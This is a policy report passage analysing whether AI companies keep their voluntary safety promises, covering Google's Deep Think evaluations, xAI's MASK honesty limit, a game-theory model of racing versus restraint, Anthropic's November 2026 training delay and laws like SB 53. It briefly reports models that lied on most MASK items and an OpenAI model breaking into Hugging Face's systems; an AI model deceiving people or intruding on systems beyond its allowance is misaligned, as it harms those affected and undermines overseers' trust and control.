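Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked for new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which is plausible but not proven.

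xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually precise rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%, just inside the limit. If xAI worked to bring the score down, the rule had some effect, but a company that cared about honesty for its own sake would hardly have been content with 49%.

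All three companies argued that their rule did not cover the case, and none said that it no longer felt bound. This suggests that they saw some disadvantage in openly breaking a promise. It also shows how easily a company can avoid that disadvantage when it both writes and interprets its own rules. xAI's numerical limit was harder to dispute than OpenAI's wording, because anyone could compare two numbers.

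### A game between two companies

Anthropic's argument about competitors depends on what its leaders think those competitors will do. A simple game shows why, in which two companies each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The table gives one company's payoffs.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the other company restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4p. If racing alone pays 3, racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better when 4p is more than 2 + p, so p must exceed two-thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will. If racing alone pays 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any p, so both companies race even though both would prefer joint restraint. This is the prisoner's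 dilemma, as in the example of the two exporting countries.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry in the second way, but companies' own statements mostly fit the first. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Their letter, reproduced in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says that each company is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI,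 xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support.

Companies' statements in favor of restraint are weak evidence of which game they are in. A company that gains most by racing while the others hold back would also praise restraint. A conditional promise to slow down is just as ambiguous. It makes sense in an assurance game, where each company prefers restraint if the others also hold back, but a company that intends to race can safely make the same promise if it expects the condition never to be met. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this objection to Anthropic's pledge earlier in 2026 to slow down if every rival did.

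Restraint is harder with more competitors. Suppose a company has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, and any one of them would spoil the result by racing. The chance that all four hold back is about 66%, just under the two-thirds that restraint requires.

An international body could change the payoffs by teaching companies about the danger of racing. Suppose it convinces both companies that racing is more dangerous than they had thought, so that any outcome in which somebody races is worth 2 less to each of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is now worth 3, racing together 0 and restraining alone −2, while mutual restraint is still worth 4. If p is the probability that the other company restrains itself, restraint is worth 6p − 2 and racing 3p. Restraint is therefore better when p exceeds two-thirds, and the dilemma has become an assurance game. The same thing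 would happen if the companies learned nothing new but came to care more about the danger, which would be a change of preference.

Teaching only one company new preferences would not stop either from racing. That company would know that its rival still gained from racing, and would expect it to race. It would then get 0 from racing and −2 from restraint, so it would race too, and outside observers could not tell that its preferences had changed.

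Verification by inspectors who could show each company what the other was doing might raise p from 0.5 to 0.9, enough to make restraint the better choice in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has the higher payoff however likely the other company is to hold back, so verification would help only if a company caught cheating faced a penalty, such as a fine or the other company's return to racing. A fine of more than 2 for racing would make restraint the better choice whatever the other company did.

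Verification is still at an early stage. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic has since offered six METR staff access close to that of employees, and OpenAI has promised something similar. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not only ad hoc slowdowns.

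### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic then announced, on 30 November 2026, that it would put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment with human values. No rule required the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident had prompted it, and it would continue if the company was not satisfied by January.

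In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented Anthropic's actions as first steps towards laws that he wanted for everyone. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wanted the law to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. He still opposed a full pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

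*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made within a day. In the group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days while Anthropic's other research continues, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If the company kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

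Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Amodei defends the six weeks by arguing that American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so even a short delay is a substantial concession. He measures what Anthropic gives up relative to its competitors, while the forecasters measure how much later the danger arrives. Anthropic's loss is the better measure for judging its motives. But Anthropic cannot be giving up very much if the delay hardly slows its progress.

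Outsiders cannot confirm the loss either. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough.

### Conviction, reputation or expected regulation

Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, after the largest stock market flotation on record, and they rose by 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, so the timing of the announcement is a reason for suspicion. The essay may explain little of the rise, though, because a major index was adding the shares at the close that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

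Anthropic had decided on a delay before its IPO. Its investor filing of 26 October disclosed that it had put off training a new model for more than a month, apparently the same delay. The filing listed the delay among the risks to the business and warned that pauses could postpone revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A company that wanted only good publicity would probably not have presented its caution to investors as a business risk.

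According to the filing, Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, which is a narrower motive than the one in the essay. A stolen model could be dangerous, but the model is also Anthropic's most valuable product, and any company might spend six weeks improving security to protect such a product. The work on alignment is harder to explain by commercial interest alone.

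Reputation is still a strong motive, and Amodei openly relies on it. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". In this report's terms, it is social influence backed by competition for staff, and it works whether or not the other companies care about safety. Anthropic faces reputational pressure too. It told investors that a serious safety incident at any leading AI company could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

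Expected regulation explains the delay less well. No expected law would have required Anthropic to postpone training in November, and President Trump had rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Expected regulation does help explain the essay's proposals, since a company that expects rules has good reason to suggest ones it can accept, which would also bind its competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz had interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay goes slightly further than that.

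The company probably delayed out of concern about the danger and an interest in security, and publicised the delay for the sake of its reputation. The concern seems to come from a change of belief. Amodei wrote in September that he had become convinced over the previous few months that preventing the risks required slower progress, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. He did not say that he had come to care more about safety. OpenAI similarly paused some training after one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Both companies learned about the risks from their own technology, and there is no sign that an international body taught them.

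January will be a better test of Anthropic's conviction. If its security work is unfinished and a competitor has just released a stronger model, a longer delay would be good evidence of conviction, because Anthropic would give up more and gain little further publicity. An early start would not rule out conviction, since the security work may be finished.

### How voluntary frameworks became legal duties

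Companies wrote the first frameworks when no law required them. Legislators then built on those frameworks in California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice and New York's RAISE Act, whose requirements are largely the same as SB 53's. According to Gallagher, legislators took this approach because the companies understood their systems best and a bill that replaced the companies' methods would have had little chance of passing.

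SB 53 turned a promise into a legal duty but let each company decide most of what it promised. A developer can satisfy the law with a weak framework, and the law does not stop it from weakening a strong one. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's separate compliance document for SB 53 defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed promises stayed in the RSP, outside the law. California could therefore do nothing when Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

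She proposes that outside experts write the standards under a regulator's supervision, as they do for company accounts in the United States. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues that leaving standards open makes SB 53 better, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to specify them.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state transparency laws but argues that transparency is no longer enough. In Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn the approach of SB 53 and the RAISE Act into federal law. The Act would also add an emergency power to shut systems down and would permanently override the states' own rules, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

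The federal government also found another way to put pressure behind a voluntary arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October 2026, concludes that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. A company may cooperate with the framework voluntarily, but it does so knowing that the government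 has forced a competitor to withdraw its models.

It is hard to find a clean test of whether AI companies keep promises that nobody enforces. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's policy had little legal backing, but its models had not yet reached the thresholds that would have made the policy most burdensome. By the time the burden grew in 2026, companies also faced laws and official pressure. For instance, when OpenAI called its framework ambiguous in February, SB 53 was already in force, and admitting a breach might have exposed the company to a fine. Even the risk reports that Anthropic promised in version 3.0 overlap with reports that Californian law and the EU code require, as Williams and Freund note.

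The 14-day wait comes closer to a pure test. No law requires it, it imposes some burden every time Anthropic trains a better model, and the company can end the experiment without penalty. But the test only works if someone can see whether Anthropic keeps to the wait. Evaluators inside the company might be able to, but once they can report a breach, concern for its reputation also gives Anthropic a reason to comply.
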